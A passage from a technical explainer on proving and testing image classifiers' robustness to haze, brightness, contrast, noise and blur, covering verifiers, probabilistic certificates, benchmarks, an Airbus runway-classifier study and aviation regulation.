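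VeriVis can also check a rough imitation of fog, made by smoothing a fixed fog mask with windows of different sizes and laying it over the photograph. These checks found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, Google's service and one of the steering networks. Only the smoothness of the mask varies, so even an exhaustive check does not cover fog of a different density.

### From a grid to a proof

Enumeration works because there are no images between neighbouring entries in the list. An ordinary grid of haze levels skips the images between its points, so proving robustness from it requires a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the haze changes.

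The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score. Suppose the margin changes by at most L per unit change in corruption level (L is called a Lipschitz constant). On a grid with spacing h, every level is within h/2 of a grid level, so its margin is at least the margin at the nearest grid level minus Lh/2. If every tested margin is larger than Lh/2, the classifier gives the correct label at every level, including those between grid levels.

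For example, the two-pixel classifier from the first section has a score of 0.3 − 0.6ε under haze, so L is 0.6. Tests at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give a lowest score of 0.06. With h = 0.1, Lh/2 is 0.03. The lowest score is above this, so the five tests prove robustness for all haze up to 0.4.

Here the formula gave the slope. Running a network gives only a lower bound on how fast its scores can change, however many tests are run, because a steeper change could lie between any two of them. An upper limit has to come from the network's weights or from a training method that enforces one. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) describes an earlier method, DeepGO, which computes the range of a network's outputs without examining its internals, but it also requires the network to have such a limit.

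A crude upper limit on the slope is easy to calculate but usually far too high. A mid-grey colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a straight-line distance of √(3,072 × 0.5²), or about 28, from blank white. If each of a network's five layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, the network can stretch that distance up to 32-fold. The difference between two scores can then change by up to √2 × 28 × 32, or about 1,250, over the full range of haze. With margins of 1 at every grid level, a proof would need more than 600 tests, or about 20,000 if the network had ten such layers. The real slope may be hundreds of times smaller, but showing that takes the kind of analysis that verifiers do.

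### What random levels can show

Without a slope limit, testing can still support a weaker statement about the share of levels that fail. Let q be that share for one picture and one range of levels. The classifier labels the picture correctly at a randomly drawn level with probability 1 − q, and at all of n independently drawn levels with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.1% or more, the chance of n correct answers in a row is at most 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

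n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2,

so 2,995 random levels without an error give 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of levels fail. The 95% describes the procedure: a picture with a failure share of 0.1% or more would pass at most one time in 20. An engineer who runs the test on thousands of pictures should expect some undeserved passes.

Reducing the chance of an undeserved pass from one in 20 to one in a billion takes only about 20,700 draws. Showing a smaller failure share takes many more, about three million to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one level in a million fails. No number of draws can show that the share is zero. On a haze range from 0 to 1, a share just under 0.1% could be a failing stretch almost 0.001 wide, and a car may well encounter haze within that stretch.

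The failure share also depends on the scale used to measure corruption. For instance, levels drawn uniformly from DeepCert's blur scale are mostly mild. The failure share predicts the failure rate on the road only if each level is drawn in proportion to how often it occurs there.

If some tests fail, a Clopper–Pearson interval gives the corresponding bound. One error in 2,995 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper about testing learned control policies, points out that this method holds for any sample size but needs independent draws. Ten thousand frames from one drive through fog are not independent draws.

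### Probabilistic certificates

Researchers also call some methods built on such statements certification. These methods allow some levels to fail, so their result is not a certificate in the sense used so far. The result applies to the network as it stands, with no voting over corrupted copies.

*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) records how far the network's scores move in each test, to get more information from it. The scores are probabilities that add up to one. Let d be half the gap between the two highest scores on the clear picture. If every score moves by less than d, the label cannot change, because the highest score falls by less than half the gap and every other score rises by less than half.

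CC-Cert then estimates how likely a movement of d or more is. Writing Z for the largest movement of any score, it uses the Chernoff–Cramér inequality, which holds for every positive t:

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td).

The method estimates the average on the right from 200 random corruptions and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It repeats this 30 times, keeps the highest of the 30 bounds and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin. Each image therefore takes 6,000 runs of the network.

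Pautov and colleagues tried this on 500 CIFAR-10 test images for each corruption. The networks labelled "augmented" in the table were trained with corrupted images. Clear accuracy was measured on the full test set.

| Corruption | Network | Clear accuracy | Correct on a grid of 20 levels | Failure share certified below 10⁻⁴ | Failure share certified below 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | Ordinary | 91.18% | 58.4% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
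| Brightness, up to 40% | Augmented | 88.67% | 65.0% | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| Contrast, up to 40% | Ordinary | 91.18% | 91.6% | 69.6% | 62.4% |
| Contrast, up to 40% | Augmented | 88.67% | 88.0% | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| Gaussian blur, up to 3 pixels | Ordinary | 91.18% | 12.2% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Gaussian blur, up to 3 pixels | Augmented | 81.11% | 60.4% | 57.8% | 57.2% |

For blur, training matters far more than the certification method. Combining corruptions greatly reduces robustness. When contrast and brightness changed together, the ordinary network misclassified each of the 500 pictures at one or more grid points. Results for two separate corruptions do not predict the result for their combination.

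There is reason to doubt the last column, because 6,000 draws cannot by themselves support a failure share of one in ten billion. CC-Cert gets this number by extrapolation. If the scores barely move in any of the tests, it infers that a movement as large as d is extremely rare. This assumes that the distribution of exp(tZ) is skewed towards high values and has a spread roughly as large as its average. The assumption fails for a network whose scores are steady at almost all levels but jump within one narrow range. If that range covers 0.001% of the levels, 6,000 random draws miss it 94% of the time.

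In the paper's own results for scaling combined with brightness, 10.4% of pictures had a certified failure share below 10⁻¹⁰, but only 10.2% were classified correctly at every grid point. If both figures refer to the same 500 pictures, at least one picture had the strongest certificate and a known error. The error may lie at the very end of the range, which a grid can include but a random draw almost never hits, or the assumption may have failed.

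PRoA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, makes no such assumption. It draws random corruptions until it can decide whether the share of failures is below a chosen tolerance, which they set at 5%. For brightness and contrast changes of up to 30%, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 72.6% of pictures correctly at every point on the grid, yet PRoA certified 83.8%. At least 11 pictures in 100 were therefore certified despite an error on the grid. The certificate allows this because it tolerates failures at up to 5% of corruption levels, though few people would guess that from the word "certified". PRoA does work on large networks. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, it needed about 9,950 draws and 71 seconds per picture, and certified 34% of pictures for the same corruptions.

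### Five severities for everyone

Most researchers who compare image classifiers use a fixed collection of corrupted pictures, usually ImageNet-C, rather than proofs or probabilistic certificates. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation pictures at five severities each, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every picture. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital distortions) and include fog, brightness, contrast and defocus blur.

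The usual score for a corruption adds up a network's errors over the five severities and divides the total by that of AlexNet, an old reference network. The average of these scores over all corruptions is the mean corruption error, where 100% matches AlexNet and lower is better. This average is useful for comparing networks, but five levels per corruption make a very coarse grid, and the average doesn't show which images a network gets wrong.

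Training on the benchmark's own corruptions can greatly lower the error score. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) reduced a network's mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, from 94.2% to 30.4%. But they repaired a separate copy of the network for each corruption, using that corruption at the middle severity. The 30.4% therefore comes from 15 separate networks, and a car's software would have to identify the corruption before it could select the right one.

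Large models trained on pictures from the web gain a similar advantage unintentionally. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, trained without human labels, has the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compares. Li, Klein and colleagues argue in *LAION-C* (2025) that ImageNet-C scores no longer measure how a model handles unfamiliar images, because web collections already contain blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. The scores of the models they tested had largely levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C.

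Their replacement, LAION-C, has six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, again at five severities. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, and the best models matched or beat the best people. This is a striking result about general ability, but the older benchmark is still more relevant to someone worried about haze on a road sign. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the model copes with haze because it generalises well or because it has seen a lot of haze.

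Testing at fixed severities also leaves out combinations of changes. In *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*, a Siemens study, Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) used an optimiser to search for harmful chains of up to six changes to pictures taken from trains. They limited each setting so that on its own it lowered the network's average overlap with the true railway tracks by only about 1%. Together, the changes lowered the overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.42 on city streets and 0.65 at night or in tunnels. The optimiser selected blur for all 30 groups of pictures. Such a search is good at finding failures but can't prove that there are none.

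### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images. They are much larger than the networks verifiers can handle, and many are available only as a paid service, so researchers test them with corrupted images.

An early worry was that vision-language models would report high confidence even when a picture was too poor to judge. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) gave GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus pictures with noise, defocus blur or compression at five severities, and asked how confident they were. Accuracy fell as severity rose, while stated confidence stayed too high. In one case, mild noise caused GPT-4V to miss the tag on a sheep's ear and report nothing unusual, with 95% confidence. Each set had only 13 to 36 questions, and the measured size of the effect is out of date because newer models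 have replaced all three, but the question is still relevant.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 newer open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on 49 kinds of image change. Most of the changes had mild effects. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, nine of the models lost an average of only 1.6 percentage points when the pictures were made much darker. The worst change, a form of enlargement, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. The models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, which may do better.

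Glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by shuffling nearby pixels, lowered scores by 8.1 points at its lowest severity. Saxena and colleagues emphasize that this is worse than severe darkening, but the two corruptions' severity settings are on different scales. Comparing severities within glass blur is more informative. On both of their question sets, the average loss was largest at low severity and smallest at high severity. A tester who tried only the strongest glass blur, assuming that weaker blur would be easier, would have underestimated the damage.

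## Brightness and contrast proofs for an Airbus runway classifier

Paterson and colleagues tested their networks under contrast changes but gave no proofs for those changes. Three years later, researchers from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus used the same verifier, Marabou, to prove robustness to contrast and brightness changes for a classifier that Airbus was developing. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* covers 1,145 images for a single network, compared with 30 in the DeepCert proofs.

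### The network and its pictures

While an aircraft taxis, its pilots are busy managing the flight plan, steering, and watching for anything on the tarmac. Airbus would like a camera to help them watch. The classifier's pictures come from ATTOL, an Airbus project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that ended in 2020. For that project, Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years.

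The researchers cut out greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 by 32. The network labels each image as aircraft, vehicle, person, or "negative" (no object). It has about 8,000 ReLUs and labels 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). It is a prototype, and Airbus does not intend to use it in real aircraft.

The proofs cover only the 1,145 test pictures that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Even if all of them were certified, the network would still mislabel about one unaltered test picture in seven.

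### Brightness and contrast as extra layers

For brightness, the researchers add the same number b to every pixel value x:

x′ = x + b.

The corruption level is the size of b, so a proof up to level 0.5 covers every shift from −0.5 to 0.5, darker as well as brighter. For contrast, they multiply each value's distance from a fixed grey μ by a factor t:

x′ = μ + t(x − μ).

The corruption level here is the distance of t from 1, so a proof up to 0.5 covers t from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers set μ to the mean pixel value, 0.2585, a fairly dark grey.

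DeepCert's contrast formula only stretches values, and stretches them away from mid-grey. The runway formula also squeezes them together, and this half of the range turns out to be an old acquaintance. Write ε for 1 − t, and the formula becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

which is DeepCert's haze formula with μ as the colour of the haze. A contrast certificate up to 0.9 therefore includes a certificate for dark grey haze up to level 0.9. White fog is a different corruption and would need its own proof.

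Each formula has its own corruption layer, and the two layers differ. The brightness layer has one input for each of the 1,024 pixels and one more for b. It adds b to every pixel and passes the results on. To check a particular picture, the user fixes the pixel inputs to its values and leaves only b free, so the same enlarged network works for every picture.

The contrast layer has a single input, t. The weight for each pixel is x − μ and the constant is μ. Because these values depend on the picture, every picture needs its own enlarged network.

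### Adding noise

The brightness layer has a useful side effect. Its pixel inputs don't have to stay fixed. If the user lets each of them move a little, independently of the others, the query covers a pixel-wise bound and a brightness change at the same time. The researchers call the pixel-wise part "noise". Writing n for the noise at one pixel, the value that reaches the network is

x + n + b,

a plain sum of two unknowns and a constant, which Marabou can handle.

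With contrast, the same trick gives

μ + t(x + n − μ) = μ + t(x − μ) + tn.

The last term multiplies two unknowns, t and n. Most verifiers, including Marabou, work with sums of unknowns and with ReLUs, so they can't handle this term directly. The researchers conclude that there is no immediate way to combine contrast with noise, and they proved robustness to contrast only on its own.

Adding the noise after the contrast change avoids this problem. The formula becomes μ + t(x − μ) + n, where x is a constant, so no two unknowns are multiplied together. This order is also closer to how a camera works, at least for sensor noise, because the light has changed before it reaches the sensor. A proof for this order can also cover the original one, though it includes some cases that the original order cannot produce. For contrast up to 0.5, t is at most 1.5, so noise of 0.02 before the contrast change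 is at most 0.03 afterwards, and a proof with a bound of 0.03 includes it. Contrast and brightness combine in the same way, as μ + t(x − μ) + b. That query has two free inputs and should not be much harder than the ones the researchers ran.

### Following the boundary through a grid

For each picture, the researchers wanted an answer for every combination of five noise bounds (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2) and six brightness levels (0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1). One of these 30 combinations leaves the picture unchanged and needs no proof. Running the verifier on the other 29 for all 1,145 pictures would take more than 33,000 calls.

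Many of these calls are unnecessary because the corruption sets are nested in both directions, so a proof for one cell also covers milder cells, and an error in one cell also occurs in harsher ones. The proved and refuted cells therefore form two blocks separated by a single staircase-shaped boundary, and the search only has to follow that boundary.

The search starts at the highest noise bound with no brightness change. If Marabou finds an error, every cell further along that row contains the same error, so the search moves down to the next noise bound. If Marabou finds a proof, every cell below it in that column is proved too, so the search moves across to the next brightness level. In the last row or column, it switches to binary search.

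Here is how that could go for one picture. The results are invented, and the numbers in brackets give the order of the calls:

| Noise | Brightness 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | error (1) | error | error | error | error | error |
| 0.15 | error (2) | error | error | error | error | error |
| 0.1 | error (3) | error | error | error | error | error |
| 0.05 | proof (4) | proof (5) | error (6) | error | error | error |
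| 0 | unchanged | proof | proof | proof (7) | proof (8) | error (9) |

Nine calls settle all 29 cells. On an m × m grid, the number of calls grows in proportion to m, whereas checking every cell would take m² calls.

In practice, verifiers sometimes give no answer for a cell, and the search then can't infer anything from that cell about its neighbours. It marks the cell as unknown, runs a binary search over the lower noise bounds in the same column, and moves on to the next brightness level.

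In the experiment, the search called Marabou 13,231 times and deduced 59% of the results without a call. Contrast had only one row of nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, so an ordinary binary search was enough. It made 3,915 calls, 62% fewer than the 10,305 a full check would have made. The reduction in time is probably smaller than the reduction in calls, since cells close to the boundary tend to be the slow ones.

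### Contrast results

The contrast results are nearly complete. These are the counts at five of the nine levels:

| Contrast change up to | Proved | Error found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1,009 | 136 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 490 | 654 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The columns add up to 1,145 at every level, and the corresponding calls total 3,915, as the researchers report. The 197 pictures that the network got wrong from the start should also count, which makes the certified accuracy 82% at level 0.1, 63% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.9.

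The handful of queries without an answer stopped after about a minute on average, though the limit was 22,500 seconds, a little over six hours. Something other than the time limit must have ended them, perhaps a lack of memory or a numerical problem. Average times for successful proofs ranged from 19 seconds to just under five minutes.

A contrast change of 0.1 moves a white pixel by 0.074 and most other pixels by less. A person would hardly notice it, but it is enough to change the label on 42 pictures, almost 4% of those the network had classified correctly.

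The 241 proofs at level 0.9 need some caution for a different reason. At this level, t goes down to 0.1, where the picture is close to a flat grey square. Pictures that already have the label the network gives such a square will tend to pass, as DeepCert's 50 km/h signs did in thick haze. If the runway network labels a grey square "negative", many of the 241 proofs could be for pictures of empty tarmac. Counting the proofs in each class would show whether they are.

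### Brightness results, and what noise does to them

The results for brightness alone look even better, though they leave out 48 of the 1,145 pictures. At the largest level, 0.5, the researchers report 958 proofs and 139 errors, so 87% of the remaining 1,097 pictures were proved. The 48 pictures are missing even from the cell with no brightness change, so the search apparently ended before it reached the bottom row for them. The researchers allowed the search 80 hours per picture.

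With noise, the number of proofs collapses. In this table, "no answer" is what remains of the 1,145 pictures after subtracting the proofs and errors:

| Noise up to | Brightness change up to | Proved | Error found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 48 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 48 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 235 | 325 | 585 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 543 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 14 | 829 | 302 |
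| 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1,087 | 56 |

At a noise bound of 0.05, Marabou proved only 235 pictures robust and reached no answer on more than half, so the true share of robust pictures could be anywhere from 21% to 72%. The drop from 1,073 proofs to 235 is therefore partly a failure of the network and partly a failure of the verifier, and the published counts don't show how much each contributed. At 0.1 there is much stronger evidence that the network itself fails, because Marabou found actual errors for 829 pictures.

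Marabou directly returned 8,157 proofs and errors, which leaves about 5,000 of the 13,231 calls without a result. So many went unanswered because noise queries let each pixel vary separately. A query about brightness alone has one free input and took 70 to 84 seconds to prove on average. A noise query has 1,024 free inputs, and the few proofs at a bound of 0.1 without any brightness change took over half an hour each.

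One entry in the published table doesn't fit with the rest. For noise of 0.05 and a brightness change of 0.5, the table lists 1,093 errors and 52 proofs, which add up to all 1,145 pictures. At a brightness change of 0.4, the errors and proofs add up to only 602. The figure of 1,093 may be a mistake, but the 52 proofs are in line with the 69 at 0.4.

The researchers conclude that the network is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast changes. They find this somewhat reassuring, since outdoor lighting is hard to predict and engineers can reduce sensor noise. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the direction of the result was guaranteed and the experiment could only show how big the difference is. A brightness change of 0.05 changes every pixel by 0.05, which is one of the patterns a noise bound of 0.05 allows, so no network could be less robust to brightness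 than to noise at the same number. The same is true of contrast, where a level of 0.1 changes no pixel by more than 0.074.

A pixel-wise bound is also stricter than the word "noise" suggests. It covers the worst possible pattern, in which each of the 1,024 pixels changes in whichever direction is most likely to cause an error. Noise from heat and electronics in a camera isn't selected that way. A network with errors inside the bound may still cope with nearly all the noise a real sensor produces, and simple sampling would be a better test of that.

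### Over-exposed pictures

A more serious problem is that neither formula limits pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1. Adding 0.4 to a pixel of 0.8 gives 1.2, which is brighter than white, but a real camera would record 1.

At small levels, only very bright and very dark pixels can leave the valid range of 0 to 1. At a brightness level of 0.5, practically all pixels can, because those above 0.5 exceed 1 when the image brightens and those below 0.5 fall below 0 when it darkens. With contrast up to 0.9, pixels above 0.65 or below 0.12 can leave the range.

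The two-pixel picture (0.8, 0.2) shows how a proof that ignores the cut-off can miss a failure. Its classifier is right when the left pixel is brighter than the right one by more than 0.3. Adding b to both pixels leaves the difference at 0.6, so without a cut-off the classifier is provably robust to any brightness change. With the cut-off, b = 0.5 raises the left pixel only to 1 and the right one to 0.7. The difference is then 0.3, and the classifier fails. The proof is mathematically correct, but this over-exposed picture isn't in the set the proof covers.

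The runway network may behave similarly, though the published results can't show how much. Image networks commonly learn units that compare neighbouring pixels, with positive and negative weights that roughly cancel. Such units hardly react when every pixel changes by the same amount, but they do react when half the picture has saturated to white and the other half has not. The 958 brightness certificates at level 0.5 hold until a picture's brightest or darkest pixel reaches the limit, and beyond that they cover pictures that no camera can produce. Some of the 139 errors may also be pictures of that kind.

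Two ReLUs per pixel could implement the cut-off, as for DeepCert's contrast formula. This would add 2,048 ReLUs to the network's 8,000, though again at most one ReLU in each pair can switch between active and inactive for brightness changes up to 0.5.

Even this would not be quite right, because the camera cuts off values before the software shrinks the picture. Each pixel of the small picture stands for a block of 7 by 7 pixels in the larger one. If half of a block is at 0.9 and half at 0.3, its average is 0.6. When the scene brightens the block by 0.3, the camera records 1 and 0.6, which average 0.8. Applying the cut-off after the shrinking gives 0.9 instead. An exact layer would have to work on all 50,176 pixels of the larger picture.

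Brightness alone is much easier to check with the enumeration that Pei and colleagues used. Brightness changes up to 0.5 produce only about 255 different stored versions of each picture. One can make each version at full size, apply the cut-off, shrink it and run the network on it. All 1,145 pictures would take roughly 292,000 runs, which is very little computation for a network this small, and the result would be exact for stored pictures. A verifier is useful when noise is added and enumeration is no longer feasible.

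### A one per cent change of contrast

A contrast range of 0.9 seems very large compared with the ranges in a similar study of aircraft pictures. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied software that works out the position and orientation of a parked airliner from an overhead photograph. A network finds 23 marked points on the aircraft, and a geometric calculation uses them to determine its pose. Proofs for this system were manageable for contrast changes up to 1% and brightness changes up to 2/255, about a sixtieth of the largest brightness range in the runway study.

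The share of cases Luo and colleagues could prove for the Boeing network depended far more on how much pose error they tolerated than on the contrast range, so the unproved cases don't show that the network is fragile. When they raised the contrast range from 0.05% to 1%, the share of proved cases fell only from 57.0% to 56.0%, though the average time more than doubled, from 80 to 176 seconds. When they made the pose tolerances 50% larger (15° of rotation about each axis instead of 10°), they could prove 87.4% of cases at a contrast range of 1%.

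The problem is also much harder because the network has 39 layers, takes 64-by-64-pixel colour images, and must keep all 23 points close to their places at once. The runway network only has to keep one of four labels ahead of the others. The geometric step adds a further approximation, so a successful proof establishes only that the pose is within tolerance with high probability.

Luo and colleagues cut off pixel values at 0 and 255 in the brightest and darkest versions of a picture, then prove robustness for every blend of these with the original. The blends differ slightly from real brightness changes. With a range of two steps, a pixel at 254 should reach white after one step of brightening and stay there, but in the blend it climbs gradually over both steps. The difference is about half a grey level and hardly matters. It would be far larger with a range like the runway study's. If brightness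 can rise by up to 0.5, a pixel at 0.8 should reach white (1.0) after a rise of 0.2, but in the blend it would only be at 0.88.

### What regulators and standards ask for

No regulator has yet decided how much such proofs would count in an application. EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A camera that helps pilots spot vehicles would probably fall under Level 1, assistance to humans. EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 dates from March 2024. In June 2026, it published a draft of the next issue (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which covers advanced automation where a person may not be present.

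The guidance consists largely of objectives that an applicant should meet. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that this is difficult for engineers because existing standards for aviation software are insufficient for systems that learn from data, and no regulatory guideline yet specifies which tools and methods would satisfy the new objectives.

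EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* applied formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, to a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. It found that these methods can serve several of EASA's objectives, including robustness. However, a bearing estimator used for maintenance on the ground is a much less demanding case than a network that processes camera images on a moving aircraft. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), a research project on approving machine learning, compared formal methods with empirical and statistical ones and worked on aligning EASA's terminology with the international standards on neural network robustness.

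Those standards come from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. The part on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability properties. ISO/IEC (2023) lists applicable methods that include solvers, such as Marabou, and abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation. The runway proofs are about stability, which ISO/IEC defines in a draft of the next part as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A stable network can still be consistently wrong, but the researchers avoided this by starting from correctly labelled pictures.

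The runway study would have trouble satisfying a regulator on the word "specified". EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Low sun on a wet runway and dusk with the floodlights on are conditions in that sense, but a brightness shift of 0.3 is not. To tell whether the proved range is wide enough, someone would have to measure how such conditions change the pixel values of this particular camera. An edge case for a camera is very often an over-exposed picture, which the formulas leave out.

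In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, a step toward binding rules. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 has no application date of its own for aircraft yet, because it applies to them through these aviation rules. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not replied to them in September. A second proposal will then adapt the general rules to each field of aviation.

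## Proofs for camera shake and box blur

The brightness and contrast formulas in the runway study change each pixel independently of its neighbours. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so it needs a different corruption layer. Paterson and colleagues tested their networks on blur but proved nothing about it. Later researchers found a simple way to prove robustness to camera shake, which smears a picture along a line, and box blur, which averages each pixel with the square of pixels around it.

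### Kernels

An image program blurs a picture by convolution with a kernel, a small grid of weights. It centres the grid on a pixel, multiplies every pixel under the grid by the weight above it, and uses the sum as the centre pixel's new value. It does this for every pixel, and for each colour separately. DeepCert's Gaussian blur is a convolution whose weights follow a bell curve.

Take a patch of 3 by 3 pixels with a bright line from top left to bottom right. Its rows are (0.9, 0.3, 0), (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) and (0, 0.3, 0.9). Four kernels do the following to its centre pixel:

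| Kernel | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | New centre value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.9 |
| Box blur | 1/9 each | 1/9 each | 1/9 each | 0.433 |
| Camera shake at 45° | 0, 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 | 0.3 |
| Sharpening | 0, −1/4, 0 | −1/4, 2, −1/4 | 0, −1/4, 0 | 1.5 |

The 45° shake runs across the bright line and cuts the centre to a third of its value, whereas a 135° shake would run along the line and leave the centre at 0.9.

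The weights in each kernel add up to one, so an evenly coloured area keeps its brightness. The blur kernels also have no negative weights, so each new value lies between the darkest and brightest pixels under the grid. Blurred images therefore stay within the valid range of 0 to 1, and proofs about blur avoid the over-exposure problem of the runway study. Sharpening can produce values above this range, such as 1.5.

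### Every kernel at once

The first attempt at a proof, *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, 2022), aimed to cover all kernels of a given size together. It finds the lowest and highest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets the pixel take any value between them, independently of the others. In the example, the centre pixel ranges from 0 to 0.9. An ordinary verifier can use these ranges directly because they are pixel-wise bounds, although their width varies from pixel to pixel.

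A successful proof covers every kernel of that size whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. The ranges can't be narrower, since a kernel with a single weight of 1 in the right place copies the lowest or highest neighbour. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed also list image enhancement among the changes they cover, but the proof doesn't cover sharpening, as the value of 1.5 shows.

The ranges include far more than blurred pictures. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed used MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in white on black. With a 3×3 neighbourhood, every pixel in a pen stroke one or two pixels wide has a black neighbour, so the ranges allow it to turn black. The whole digit can then vanish, and the verifier has to show that the network still classifies the blank picture as, say, a 7. With a 5×5 neighbourhood, strokes up to four pixels wide can vanish too. Blurring could only do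 this with a different kernel at every pixel, each chosen to erase the digit.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed ran the method with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier, on 50 MNIST digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. At best, they certified 30% of the correctly classified digits, for a convolutional network and 3×3 kernels. Most of the MNIST networks lost robustness once the kernels grew beyond 13×13, but the smallest one did not. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed suggest that it had never learned fine detail, so losing that detail didn't affect it. However, kernels that large can make almost any digit vanish, so a certificate requires the network to give a blank image the digit's own label. It seems more likely that the smallest network did this, just as DeepCert's networks labelled a blank sign "50 km/h".

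Brückner and Lomuscio later reran this method on larger networks, with kernels from 3×3 to 9×9. It proved robustness in none of the 788 queries. In 784 of them, the verifier found an image in the corruption set that the network misclassified, so a better verifier would not have helped. The other four queries timed out.

### One kernel and one level

Brückner and Lomuscio use a less general method, which takes one blur at a time and varies only its strength. They write this strength as z, and it is the corruption level ε here. At ε = 0 the kernel leaves the image unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is the chosen blur. In between, each weight changes linearly with ε.

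For the 45° shake, there are three kinds of weight:

- The centre weight goes from 1 to 1/3, so it is 1 − 2ε/3.
- The weights at top right and bottom left go from 0 to 1/3, so each is ε/3.
- The other six stay at 0.

The weights sum to 1 − 2ε/3 + 2ε/3 = 1 at every level, so the picture's brightness doesn't change. For a shake across s pixels, the centre weight is 1 − (1 − 1/s)ε and each of the other weights on the line is ε/s.

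The whole kernel is B + εA, where B is the "no change" kernel and A holds the slopes: −2/3 in the centre, 1/3 in the two corners and 0 elsewhere. Convolution only multiplies and adds, so the two parts can be handled separately. Writing ∗ for convolution,

x ∗ (B + εA) = x ∗ B + ε(x ∗ A).

Both convolutions on the right involve only fixed numbers, so any machine learning library can compute them before the verifier starts. The results become the corruption layer, whose single input is ε. Its constants are the values of x ∗ B, and its weights are the values of x ∗ A. For the centre pixel of the example, the constant is 0.9 and the weight is −0.6, so the layer outputs 0.9 − 0.6ε.

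The verifier can split the range of ε very finely because ε is the only input. Ten rounds of halving produce 1,024 pieces, each about a thousandth of the range. The older method lets every pixel vary. Halving once the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so Brückner and Lomuscio had to split on ReLUs for that method instead.

The approach also extends to several blurs at once by adding one input and one convolution for each, though all the published experiments use a single input. The input ranges need to be chosen carefully, because if a horizontal and a vertical 3×3 shake could both reach full strength at once, the centre weight would be 1 − 2/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which no real blur has.

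### How much blur the networks withstand

The largest network in the experiments was a ResNet18, a common design with 11.7 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Brückner and Lomuscio took 50 pictures that it classified correctly. For box blur, the numbers certified were:

| Kernel | Up to 0.2 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 0.8 | Up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 37 | 32 |
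| 5×5 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| 7×7 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 22 | 14 |
| 9×9 | 46 | 43 | 37 | 22 | 10 |

No query reached the 30-minute time limit, so every picture missing from these counts has a known counterexample. The slowest box-blur setting, 9×9 up to 0.6, took about five minutes per picture on average. The noise proofs for the runway network were much less conclusive and could leave more than half of the pictures without an answer. The size of the network mattered less than the size and strength of the blur.

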